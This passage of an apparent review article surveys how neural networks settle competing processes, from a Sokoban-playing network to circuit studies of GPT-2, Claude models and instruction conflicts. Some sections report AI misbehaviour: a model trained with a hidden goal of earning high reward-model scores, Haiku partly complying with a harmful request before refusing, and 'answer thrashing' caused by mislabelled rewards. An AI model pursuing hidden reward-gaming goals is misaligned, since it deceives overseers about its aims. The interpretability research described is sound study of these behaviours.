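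The researchers used ablation to check that the path channels store the plans. They erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous move and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also tested a random 37 of the path channels. This reduced the solve rate by 41.3%, so group size explains only part of the gap. The experiment shows where the network stores its plans, but not how it chooses between them.

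### Two routes to the same target

To study the choice, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level where a box had two equally good routes: down then right, or right then down. Both routes appeared in the path channels at the start, with similar strength at the box's square. Over the next two moves, the slightly stronger route silenced the other.

The kernels that connect the channels explain how. At each square, a planned push in one direction strengthens itself and weakens the plans for the other three directions. The self-strengthening makes it easier for a lead to grow. If each competitor in the toy circuit also excites itself with strength a, the gap between them follows

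dd/dt = (w + a − 1)·d + (s₁ − s₂)

A lead now grows whenever w and a add up to more than 1, so weaker inhibition is enough. The network's equations are more complicated, but they combine the same two effects. Both effects were present after 19 million training moves, less than 1% of the total.

When the researchers cut the links between the "down" and "right" channels, neither route could suppress the other, and both stayed active. This result satisfies the release test, although it comes from one specially built level.

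Suppressed plans also become active without intervention by researchers. Suppose the agent intends to push one box right from a square and, later, another box down from the same square. Long-term channels, which don't take part in the winner-take-all competition, hold the later push while the short-term "right" channel inhibits the short-term "down" channel. Once the agent has made the first push, that inhibition ends and the later plan moves into the short-term "down" channel. This looks like disinhibition in the basal ganglia, except that the inhibition comes from the channel for a competing direction rather than a separate selector.

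The network therefore selects routes in a distributed way, through mutual inhibition among four directions, which takes few resources with so few competitors. Two features could still make it look centralized. First, every square uses the same kernel weights, so cutting one link disturbs contests all over the board, but each contest is local and no component compares them all. Second, every move passes through four channels that spread the chosen direction across the whole grid for the final layers to use. When the researchers edited these channels to produce a different move, the agent made that move 99.7% of the time. However, the channels mainly pass on the result of earlier competition, as the nerves leading to a muscle do, so strong control over the output isn't evidence that a component makes the choice.

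Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels, extension kernels and a similar winner-take-all pattern in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. In these networks, they identified the path channels by how well each channel's activity predicted later movements, and they read the kernels and the winner-take-all pattern from the weights. The link-cutting experiment used the main network. The mechanism is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but all five networks share a design, and a transformer trained on the same game might learn something else.

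The strongest route isn't always the best one. The researchers gave the network two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, it chose the shorter. A route's salience seems to depend on how soon and how strongly it connects, not on its length. This works well in ordinary play because shorter routes usually connect first.

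On large boards, long plans fade before they are complete. Multiplying the weights that maintain them by 1.2 kept the plans active and let the network solve bigger levels. A larger factor made plans too persistent, and the network could get stuck on a wrong path it could no longer erase.

Taufeeque and colleagues still don't know how the agent switches between boxes. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first, which saves steps. Choosing a box is more like an animal's choice between feeding and drinking than choosing a route is, and the agent could use a different mechanism for each.

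The rival directions are not subagents, because they have no goals of their own. The same kernels construct both routes, and both routes lead to the same target. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, but that term applies to the network as a whole.

### Probes that predict without causing

The Sokoban network also shows how probes can mislead. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) introduced a score for checking them, which measures how often the agent makes the move that an edit to its internal plan was meant to cause. Taufeeque and colleagues calculated this score over 10,000 moves, both for edits guided by probes and for direct edits to the path channels.

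| Type of plan | Edit guided by a probe | Direct edit to path channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 20.7% | 53.2% |

A probe gives weight to any channel that helps it predict, including channels that only happen to vary with the plan. Editing those channels has little effect on the agent's move. The difference between the methods is large for the agent's own movements, but for boxes it is small and could be chance. Even the direct edits worked only about half the time, partly because the channels they change matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers counted all moves.

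A probe can find two plans in a network at once even when only one affects the output. Evidence that competing plans are active together should therefore include editing each one to see whether the output changes.

### One decision circuit for five tasks

A network trained on several tasks is a better place to look for a component that settles many different contests than a network that plays one game. Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, trained networks of 256 simulated nerve cells on five kinds of choice. The simplest was a choice between different quantities of two goods. The others involved uncertain rewards, bundles of goods, a third option, or a delay between the first offer and the second.

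In these networks, cells that favoured one option excited inhibitory cells, which mainly suppressed the cells that favoured the other option. The competition began before the network responded. The outputs for the two options were already moving apart while the output for waiting was still the strongest, which an observer who saw only the responses would have missed.

When the researchers removed all the connections between cells, the networks could no longer choose, but their activity still carried information about each offer's value. The networks therefore estimate values as the inputs arrive and compare them afterwards. This is encouraging for anyone looking for a selector, because it shows that damage can stop a network from choosing without erasing its information about the options.

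The researchers then sorted cells by the tasks in which they were most active and silenced one group at a time. Silencing the group specialized for three options mainly affected the three-option task, and silencing the group specialized for delays mainly affected the task with a delay. But silencing one shared group impaired all five tasks.

The shared group is the closest thing to a central selector in the networks described here. Its internal mutual inhibition doesn't rule out that role, since Redgrave and colleagues expected mutual inhibition inside the basal ganglia too. The tasks are a bigger problem, because all five were choices between similar goods with similar responses, and the group may be a general circuit for only that kind of decision. The group may also carry information about value, which silencing whole cells would remove along with the comparison. A stronger test would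 train one network on contests with nothing in common, then silence the shared group during trials with two options and trials with only one.

### A transformer that gates memory

Some neuroscientists extend the basal ganglia theory from actions to working memory. They propose that the basal ganglia help control what enters short-term storage in the prefrontal cortex and which stored items the brain uses later. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (Traylor, Merullo et al., 2024) tested whether a small transformer would learn similar control without built-in memory gates.

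Their task used two memory registers, each holding one symbol. Every item in a sequence contained the name of a register, a new symbol, and an instruction. The model had to answer whether the new symbol matched the one already in that register. The instruction "store" meant to replace the old symbol with the new one, and "ignore" meant to leave the register unchanged.

The transformer had two layers with two attention heads each and no feed-forward blocks. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position and attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query. In a model that solved the task perfectly, the first layer gathered the parts of each item into one position. The second layer then gave 86.8% of its attention to "store" items and 0.4% to "ignore" items.

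Path patching confirmed that the keys caused this difference. The researchers replaced only a stored item's second-layer keys with keys from a sequence in which the same item carried an "ignore" instruction. Attention moved away from the item every time, so the keys act as a gate into memory. When they instead changed the register in the query, attention moved to the symbol stored in the other register, so the queries act as a gate out of memory.

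The transformer resembles the basal ganglia in function but not in wiring. Ignored items stay in its input, and the second layer doesn't read them. The transformer doesn't erase them or hold them back with constant inhibition.

This mechanism also gates memory without choosing between actions. Attention shares add up to 100%, so items compete for attention in a weak sense. But each item's instruction determines whether it should count, and each question has one correct answer, so the task never gives the model good reasons to do two incompatible things. A gate like this could be part of a selector in a larger agent, where it might control which of several goals the agent reads before acting, but researchers would have to show that separately.

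Traylor and colleagues trained 20 more models with the same design and data. Five answered every test question correctly, and the other 15 scored between 94% and 99.99%. Three of the five perfect models quickly learned to pass both patching tests, but many of the less accurate models failed them, with scores as low as 49%. Networks can therefore behave almost identically while using different mechanisms, so a gate found in one may be absent from another.

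### When other components make up for the loss

Ablation also has a problem, because other components may compensate for the missing one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that removing one attention layer from a language model increased the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reported similar compensation for single attention heads in several models, though it was imperfect and noisy. When Oskin removed the components that contributed most to a prediction, the predicted token's score fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their contributions.

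Compensation could hide a central selector, since disabling the selector might change little if other components took over. It also complicates the release test, because a component that starts to promote a different answer after an ablation may look like a competitor released from suppression even if it is only compensating.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this compensation is opposition that was there all along. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied the signal from these main neurons gradually instead of deleting it. They called the strength of the signal λ. It is 1 in normal operation, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it matches the opposite statement.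 Within this range, the contribution of a later unit to the right answer followed nearly a straight line:

contribution = own + γ·λ

Suppose a unit has an own value of 0.5 and a slope γ of −1.5. Its normal contribution is −1.0, so it opposes the answer. Its contribution rises to +0.5 if the main signal disappears and to +2.0 if the signal reverses. The unit follows the same rule in all three cases, although it seems to start compensating when the main signal fails. Of the 81 later units that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

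Ahmad and colleagues call units with a negative slope counterweights. These act more like a brake on whatever answer the main neurons push toward, and aren't necessarily rivals. A process that favoured "false" should oppose the right answer for true statements and support it for false ones, but the clearest counterweights opposed it for both. Influence also runs only one way within a single token, because the layers run in order. Counterweights therefore add to gross conflict but don't pass the test of mutual suppression.

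The same work shows why the method of ablation matters. If m is the midpoint between a neuron's activity for a statement and for its opposite, Δ is the change from the statement to its opposite, and v is the value that researchers impose, the strength of the signal becomes

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Suppose a neuron has an activity of 6 for a true statement and 2 for the false version. Holding it at its average, 4, gives a λ of 0 and removes the distinction. If an experimenter tries to switch the neuron off by setting it to zero, this pushes the model towards "false" in both cases, because zero lies beyond the neuron's value for "false". For the true statement λ becomes −2, which is more than a complete reversal, and for the false statement it becomes +2, which doubles the normal signal.

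The evidence for this account comes mostly from one task with a one-word answer, and from units that the researchers chose because their preferred words were easy to interpret. Some compensation may work differently, particularly when an agent takes many steps. Gradually weakening a suspected selector would help to show whether opposition was already present or a backup switches on. A steady change in the other components would suggest existing opposition, while a sudden change would suggest a backup. If nothing changes, researchers should check for compensation before ruling out the selector.

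## Circuit studies of competition in language models

Taufeeque and colleagues could inspect every channel of their Sokoban network, but language models are too large for that. Researchers usually pick one kind of conflict, write thousands of prompts that provoke it, and trace which components push the model towards each answer. The results can show which competing processes were active, where in the network they interacted, and what determined the outcome, though few studies show all three equally well.

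### A false statement against a stored fact

The best-studied competition is between a fact that a model learned in training and a false statement in its prompt. *Competition of Mechanisms* uses prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model continues with "Apple" if it recalls the fact and "Google" if it copies the prompt. The paper tested GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, on 10,000 such prompts, and the much larger Pythia-6.9B on a similar set. GPT-2 copied the false statement 96% of the time.

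The researchers tracked the competition with the logit lens, which applies the model's final multiplication to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show roughly which tokens score highest at that point. The scores of both answers rose from layer to layer, so both were active at the same time. In GPT-2, the false answer's score began to exceed the other's after the fifth layer, and attention heads contributed more to its lead than feed-forward blocks did.

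Several heads in layers 7, 9 and 10 strongly promoted the false answer. Two other heads, one in layer 10 and one in layer 11, supplied about 70% of the total push in the opposite direction. Surprisingly, these two heads also attended mainly to the false word. They lowered the score of "Google" and had little effect on the score of "Apple".

The researchers then multiplied the two heads' attention to the false word by five. This changed only two of GPT-2's 33,264 attention values, but true answers rose from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia raised true answers from 30% to 50%. Switching off GPT-2's two heads reduced true answers to below 1%.

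### What the decisive heads suppress

The two heads seem to suppress copying in general, whether the copied word is true or false, rather than act as a small selector that favours truth, as these results might suggest. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced the false statement in each prompt with the true one. If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, boosting them should have had little effect on these prompts, but it made both models worse. With the heads' attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 and Pythia each gave the true answer less than 70% of the time, although the prompt had just stated it. Pythia's other replies were mostly "the" or "also".

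Suppressing a copied answer can produce the true one if the true one has the next-highest score. Suppose the copied answer, "Google", has a score of 15, the true answer, "Apple", has 14, and "the" has 12.5. If the boosted heads lower the score of "Google" by 3, "Apple" wins, although nothing has raised its score. If "Apple" had started at 11, "the" would have won.

GPT-2's results fit this explanation. In 62% of its prompts, the subject's name contained the answer, as "Honda Aviator" does. With only the attention to the false word multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 71% of these prompts but to only 23% of the others. It answered 45% of the others with neither the true word nor the false one. GPT-2 could still copy the answer from the subject's name, so some of what looked like factual recall was probably copying.

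The other re-examination, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* by Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), also reproduced the main findings in GPT-2 and Pythia. They then changed the second sentence to a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" GPT-2 gave the true answer about half the time without any change to its heads, so rewording the prompt helped about as much as the original intervention. When they also boosted the two heads, false answers fell from 2,171 to 175, but true answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751, and the remaining 1,400 or so replies gave neither answer.

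| Model and prompt | True answers, unchanged model | True answers, changed heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, repeated sentence | 4% | 50% |
| Pythia-6.9B, repeated sentence | 30% | 50% |
| GPT-2, question | 50% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, repeated sentence | 15% | 22% |

The first two rows come from *Competition of Mechanisms* and the others from Dotsinski and colleagues. In Llama, they found one head that clearly promoted copying, while support for the fact was spread over many heads. Switching off the copying head had little effect, as did boosting the two heads that most favoured the fact. Larger or newer models may spread this work over more heads. The logit lens may also miss part of what Llama does, since about half of both answers' scores appeared only in the last layer.

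The heads' influence also depends on the topic. In GPT-2, boosting them made true answers more common than false ones only for prompts about cars, computers, and the internet and telecoms. Prompts about cars and computers made up more than half of the original set, which helps explain the strong overall result. In Pythia, Campregher and colleagues found a head that supported the copied answer when the answer was a place and the true answer when it was a language. Its average effect was close to zero, so a search for heads with large average effects would have missed it.

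These studies found real competition, which occurs in the later layers at the last position in the prompt. In GPT-2, the outcome seems to depend mostly on how strongly the prompt encourages repetition. The two heads reduce copying, much like the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues described, and there is no sign that they compare the two answers.

Models that process images may divide the work similarly. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found that when an image contradicted stored knowledge, attention favoured the image while feed-forward blocks reinforced the stored knowledge. This evidence also relies on the logit lens.

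### A default of declining to answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a clearer example of a switch in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They approximated the model's feed-forward blocks with 30 million "features", units that often respond to a recognizable idea or pattern, and traced how the features affected one another. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are among its successes.

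If a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologizes and declines, because the name is unfamiliar. Some features promote naming a sport, but a stronger group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology. This group appears to be active by default whenever the text looks like a conversation between a user and an assistant. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answers "basketball".

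This resembles disinhibition in the basal ganglia, except that the "can't answer" features promote a different reply and don't seem to suppress the features for sports. The two sets of features compete through their effects on the output scores.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by changing the features' activity. When they strengthened the "known answer" features for Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, Haiku sometimes began its reply with a word such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

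The switch sometimes fails. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy didn't write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. Strongly suppressing them made Haiku decline to answer. Haiku declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

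In Redgrave and colleagues' terms, the problem is in the salience signal. The salience of answering should depend on whether the model can supply the particular fact, but the switch seems to respond to how familiar the name is. The two usually go together, so training may have put little pressure on the model to separate them. Even a perfect selector would make this mistake if it received the same signal.

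In another of the study's cases, Haiku began to comply with a harmful request because its features for harmful requests weren't active enough at first. They became active enough by the middle of the sentence, but Haiku usually finished the sentence before refusing. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that grammar and consistency with the words already written favoured continuing, while starting a new sentence made it easier to change course. Haiku therefore persisted with an action after the case against it had become strong, as an animal would if its current behaviour received too large a boost.

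### Many routes to one answer

Parallel processes don't have to compete. Lindsey and colleagues found several routes to the output in almost every prompt they examined. For the question about Jordan, both features specific to Jordan and a general push to name a sport promoted "basketball".

In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported that several language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and promote the answers that fit it. The following year, Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku combines heuristics in a fairly organized way. To add 36 and 59, one route estimates that the sum is near 92, while another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to calculate that it must end in 5.

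Neither route identifies the answer by itself, but the model adds their scores. Suppose the first route adds 3 to the score of every number from 88 to 97, and the second adds 3 to every number that ends in 5. Then 95 gets 6, while 92 and 85 get only 3. The model doesn't need to select one route and suppress the other.

Some of the same features were active when Haiku predicted the year in a journal citation from the volume number, so these heuristics aren't limited to arithmetic exercises. When asked how it had reached 95, Haiku described the school method of carrying the 1, which it hadn't used. A model's description of how it weighed two options could be equally unreliable.

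Training sometimes seems to remove the simpler of two methods. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* discusses grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples for a long time and then abruptly starts to solve new ones. The network's internal complexity typically falls at the same time, which suggests that it has discarded much of what it had memorized. Some competition between mechanisms may therefore end during training.

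A heuristic and a goal can also support the same output. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to have the hidden goal of earning high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training. Its training data included fictional research about features that reward models rate highly, such as chocolate in recipes and, in poems, a closing rhyme about the poem itself. Its developers trained it directly to produce some of these features, and it then started to produce others as well. The pull towards high scores persisted when the means changed, which meets one of the criteria for a goal.

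Features for these preferences were active in all 100 test conversations, even those on unrelated topics. When asked for the best ingredient for soup, the model answered "chocolate". The goal-related features contributed to this answer, but less than ordinary recipe features, which training had apparently linked directly to "chocolate". Suppressing the goal-related features still changed the answer to "vegetables". A heuristic can thus provide most of the support for an output that the model would not produce without a smaller contribution from a goal.

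### System instructions against user instructions

Companies that build products on a language model usually give it a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation, but users may ask for something that conflicts with it. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 pairs of conflicting instructions, such as replying in JSON, a data format, and replying in plain prose. They put one instruction in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then swapped them. A program checked which instruction each reply followed.

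All eight models in the study followed the instructions at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict. When the instructions conflicted, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10%, in Llama-3.1-8B, to 96%. Compared with a control in which both instructions were in the user's message, putting an instruction in the system prompt made three models more likely to follow it and three less likely, and made little difference to the other two. One of those two, Gemma-3-27B, has no separate place for a system prompt, so its software adds the text to the user's message.

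Balp-Straffon and colleagues then trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activity at the last token of the prompt. The best probe predicted which instruction would win with 97% accuracy, before the model had written anything. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of wording and which side had which instruction was right 80% of the time. The model's activity therefore contained information about the outcome that these surface details didn't provide.

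To see whether this information affected the outcome, the researchers added probe directions to the residual stream at layer 12 as the model wrote. They tested four conflicts, over data format, list style, verb tense and greeting, and counted only coherent replies. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised obedience to the system prompt only from 13% to 16%. The average of four probes, each trained on one conflict, raised it to 53%. In a comparison at equal strength, the individual probes produced between 11% and 26% obedience, and their average produced 40%.

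An average that works for four conflicts could be acting on one shared selector or nudging four separate contests. If the four probes were perpendicular, a push of 7 along their average, rescaled to the same length, would also be a push of 3.5 along each probe. A better test would be to use the same average on a fifth kind of conflict. The experiment covered only these four, and the data-format and verb-tense conflicts each had one arrangement, out of two, that hardly responded.

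Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, compared sources of authority in the same Llama model. Some prompts set a system instruction against a user instruction. In others, the user's message contained both instructions but attributed them to a chief executive and an intern, to the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or to a majority and a minority. Probes trained on these three social conflicts pointed in similar directions, while the probe for system against user pointed in a different direction. This suggests that the model doesn't represent all authority on a single scale.

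Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that three ways of training a probe on the same conflicts gave quite different directions. Different directions are therefore weaker evidence of different mechanisms than they seem. But Zeng used one method throughout, so the similarity of the three social conflicts is still informative.

Zeng also measured how the text of each instruction affected the score of the first token in the reply. The two instructions had opposite effects on that score in 26% of the prompts that set system against user, and in 16% of those that set majority against minority. The user's instruction usually won over the system prompt, and the majority usually won over the minority. Measuring the first token is a poor way to detect some of these conflicts, because a reply of four sentences and a reply of ten can begin with the same word. Oskin's results also suggest comparing such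 opposition with the opposition to an irrelevant token before calling it conflict.

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model uses a signal of internal conflict to guide its behaviour. The prompt included a rule for resolving disagreements in favour of either the user's answer or the model's own. The researchers then weakly injected a belief that contradicted the model's original answer, for example "New York" where it had answered "Paris". The answer flipped in 10.3% of cases when the rule favoured the new answer and in 1.4% when it favoured the original. They interpret this as evidence that the model tracks conflict and defers to the rule when conflict rises.

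Simple addition could produce the same pattern without the model monitoring anything. A rule that favours "New York" should reduce the lead of "Paris". If the lead is 1 under that rule and 3 under the other, an injection that reduces the lead by 1.5 will flip only the first answer. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by matching the leads before they inject the belief.

These studies involve conflicts over format, wording, length or facts. Conflicts between values are harder to study this way, because no simple program can check whether a reply put honesty ahead of kindness. Balp-Straffon and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for conflicts that matter for safety.

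### One selector or many local contests?

None of these studies has found a component that settles many kinds of contest. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, came closest to looking for one directly, at least for conflicts between stored facts. They trained four language models on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half had two biographies that disagreed about one fact, such as where the person had studied. For comparison, they also trained a copy of each model without the contradictions.

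In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both copies' confidence in an answer rose until about layer 40. It then fell in the copy with contradictory knowledge but kept rising in the consistent copy. The other three models showed a similar late split. Patching individual attention heads changed the answers more effectively than patching whole attention layers, but Pham and colleagues found no heads that resolved such conflicts in general. Separate circuits seemed to hold the competing facts. Answers about real people and events were harder to change. At the layer that worked best for the invented people, patching from the consistent copy flipped 21% of GPT-2 XL's answers about them but only 9% of its answers about real subjects.

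In several of these studies, competition became visible late in the network. The architecture would produce this pattern even without a shared selector there, because it adds all contributions together before the output. The logit lens exaggerates the pattern by decoding the residual stream as if it were already the output, so it can miss earlier competition that is represented in a different form.

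In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) studied conflicts between examples in a prompt. They gave models several worked examples of a hidden mathematical operation and a new case to solve. In some prompts, one example used a different operation from the rest. The odd example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points across this task and a second one, which involved inferring the meanings of invented words. On the first task, 81% of Qwen3-4B's resulting errors followed the odd example.

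Probes detected both operations in the early and middle layers, but the model strongly favored an answer only in the late layers. Jiao and colleagues identified the attention heads in those layers whose support for the right answer fell most when one example was wrong.

Both tasks require the model to infer a rule from examples that disagree, so these heads may influence only that kind of conflict. They could also process examples more generally, and so matter even when all the examples agree. Switching off a few of the identified heads raised accuracy by more than 10%, which suggests that the network can select an answer without them, sometimes more accurately.

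A component that many tasks share may not be a selector. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the circuits that Llama-3.2-3B uses for six tasks and found 17 components common to all of them. Fourteen were feed-forward blocks, half of the model's total. The other three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text. The paper tentatively describes these shared components as general-purpose machinery. Disabling such machinery would probably harm performance even when the model had only one option.

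Some components appear to determine the outcome of the same kind of competition across many prompts. Haiku's "can't answer" features affect questions about many different people, and refusal seems to depend on a fairly small set of shared features that respond to many kinds of harmful request. These components look more like separate switches for answering and for complying than like one selector that could also choose between a fact and a false statement, or between two plans.

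The tracing method could have missed a more general selector in Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues took the model's attention patterns as given and traced what happened to the information afterwards, so their graphs don't show why an attention head reads one part of the text rather than another. The small transformer that Traylor and colleagues trained controlled its memory by changing which items later layers read. If a language model chose between goals the same way, the graphs would show the effects of the choice but not how the model made it.

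## Large models observed under conflict

Circuit studies usually examine a model as it produces a single word. Longer conflicts appear in the text a model writes before it answers and in an agent's actions over many steps.

### Working out 24 and writing 48

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) includes a training transcript in which the model tried to find the area of a triangle. The model kept calculating that the area was 24 cm² and then writing 48. It noticed the error, apologized, wrote 48 again, switched to capital letters and suggested that a demon had possessed it. It then derived 24 once more and gave 48 as its final answer.

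Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing", and often saw it on problems where training had rewarded the wrong answer because of a labelling error. In the triangle problem, 48 had earned a higher reward than 24. Anthropic traced the written "48" back through the network to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was still reading the problem. Another tool, which describes a model's activations in words, produced a description of a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48. The model had apparently memorized the wrong answer but could also work out the right one.

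A feature for panic and anxiety was active during thrashing. Anthropic estimates that this feature was active in about 0.5% of training episodes. The share with thrashing was smaller, because the feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning with no expressed distress. A feature for admitting slips, such as typing errors, was active in many thrashing episodes, and a feature for frustration was active in some. Anthropic saw no distress of this kind in ordinary pilot use.

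Thrashing recurred in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimated that it occurred in around 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of roughly 0.03% for Opus 4.6. It also occurred on text such as variable names in code, where no answer key was involved, so Anthropic now suspects that memorized sequences more generally are the cause. The model usually recovered, but occasionally it gave up and returned an empty list. Across 40 examples, internal representations of stubbornness and outrage rose at the first wrong answer and stayed high until the thrashing stopped.

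Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes similar failures in deployed copies of the model. Early prototypes of a safeguard altered the model's capabilities while it was running, which led to repeated reasoning failures that looked like thrashing. So a model can thrash because of outside interference as well as because of what it learned. The version of the safeguard that Anthropic launched didn't increase apparent distress, and the company later replaced it with one that passes certain requests to a weaker model.

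In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported on a broader category, episodes in which a model commits to an answer and then reverses it at least ten times. Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate of the models Anthropic measured. Responses with these reversals were three to five times as likely to express distress. About 1% of the distress came from broken or impossible tasks, and the rest came from tasks that were hard to do or hard to check. Many reversals may therefore reflect reasonable doubt about a difficult problem rather than a failure to write an answer the model has already reached.

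### Why this isn't ordinary dithering

In dithering, closely matched options repeatedly overtake each other, but that may never have happened in the triangle transcript. The model seems to have given "48" almost every time it had to state its answer, while it got "24" when it worked through the algebra. The text leading up to the answer was different in each case.

Two fixed tendencies would be enough to produce the swings. Suppose "48" leads "24" by 3 logits whenever the text reaches "the answer is", so the model has a 95% chance of writing 48, and suppose a visible mistake makes a correction likely. The model will write 48, correct it and write 48 again, without any change in either tendency. Similarly, Prescott and colleagues' robot kept returning to the same cylinder because each action changed what it sensed next. Adding persistence would only make the model more likely to write 48.

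Other mechanisms would produce much the same text. If the two answers had equal scores and the model drew each statement independently, ten statements would contain 4.5 switches on average. A central selector without persistence could also alternate between them. Researchers would have to intervene to tell these mechanisms apart, for example by suppressing the "say 48" feature to see whether the model then settles on 24, but the card describes no such test.

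The tracing makes it plausible that two processes, recall and calculation, were pushing towards incompatible outputs. The simplest account is that their contributions add up at the output, where recall usually outweighs calculation. A central selector would make the same mistake if training had inflated the salience of 48. Neither account needs subagents, because nothing in the transcript suggests that recall was planning against calculation.

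When Anthropic interviewed Opus 4.6 about thrashing, it described a conflict between what it computes and what it is compelled to do. This matches the internal evidence but only weakly confirms it, because Anthropic had shown drafts of the system card to some of the copies it interviewed. Anthropic also has an AI judge rate signs of "internal conflict" in its simulated audits. Opus 4.6 scored lower than its predecessor, and Mythos 5.1 scored somewhat higher than Claude Opus 5. These ratings are based on transcripts, so they have the same limits as the triangle example.

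### Consistent errors and scattered ones

A model with two competing tendencies might follow one of them today and the other tomorrow. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much models vary in this way. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers defined incoherence as variance divided by total error, so a model that always makes the same mistake scores 0 and a model whose mistakes are all inconsistent scores 1.

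The measure behaves oddly for accurate models. In the study's coding tasks, each unit test, an automatic check on the code, counts as 1 if the model's code passes and 0 if it fails. The formulas then give these results for a single test:

| Passes in 30 runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 27 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

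For one test, incoherence is the pass rate. The best model in the table is the most "incoherent", although its results vary no more than the worst model's. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM raised the general objection that a model with hardly any error can score as highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer scores as coherent.

The measure is more informative over many tests, where it can distinguish models with the same average score. A model that always passes the same half of the tests has an incoherence of 0. A model that passes each test in half of its runs has an incoherence of 50%, and its failures are much less predictable.

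Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In every setting, the models were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so they also compared runs on the same question. Runs longer than the median for that question were clearly more incoherent than shorter ones, but about as accurate.

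That still doesn't show that long reasoning causes scattered answers. A run may be long because the model made an early mistake and kept trying to recover. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* also argues that the experiments don't settle the question of reasoning length. The study's own results give another reason for doubt, since incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4 when the researchers deliberately gave the models a larger reasoning budget.

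The effect of model size depended on the task. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights, larger models were less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small transformers, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger transformers got closer to that point, but bias shrank faster with size than variance did. The transformers seem to have learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

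Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, incoherence is 75%, and averaging ten answers reduces it to 23%. Averaging can't undo an action that an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

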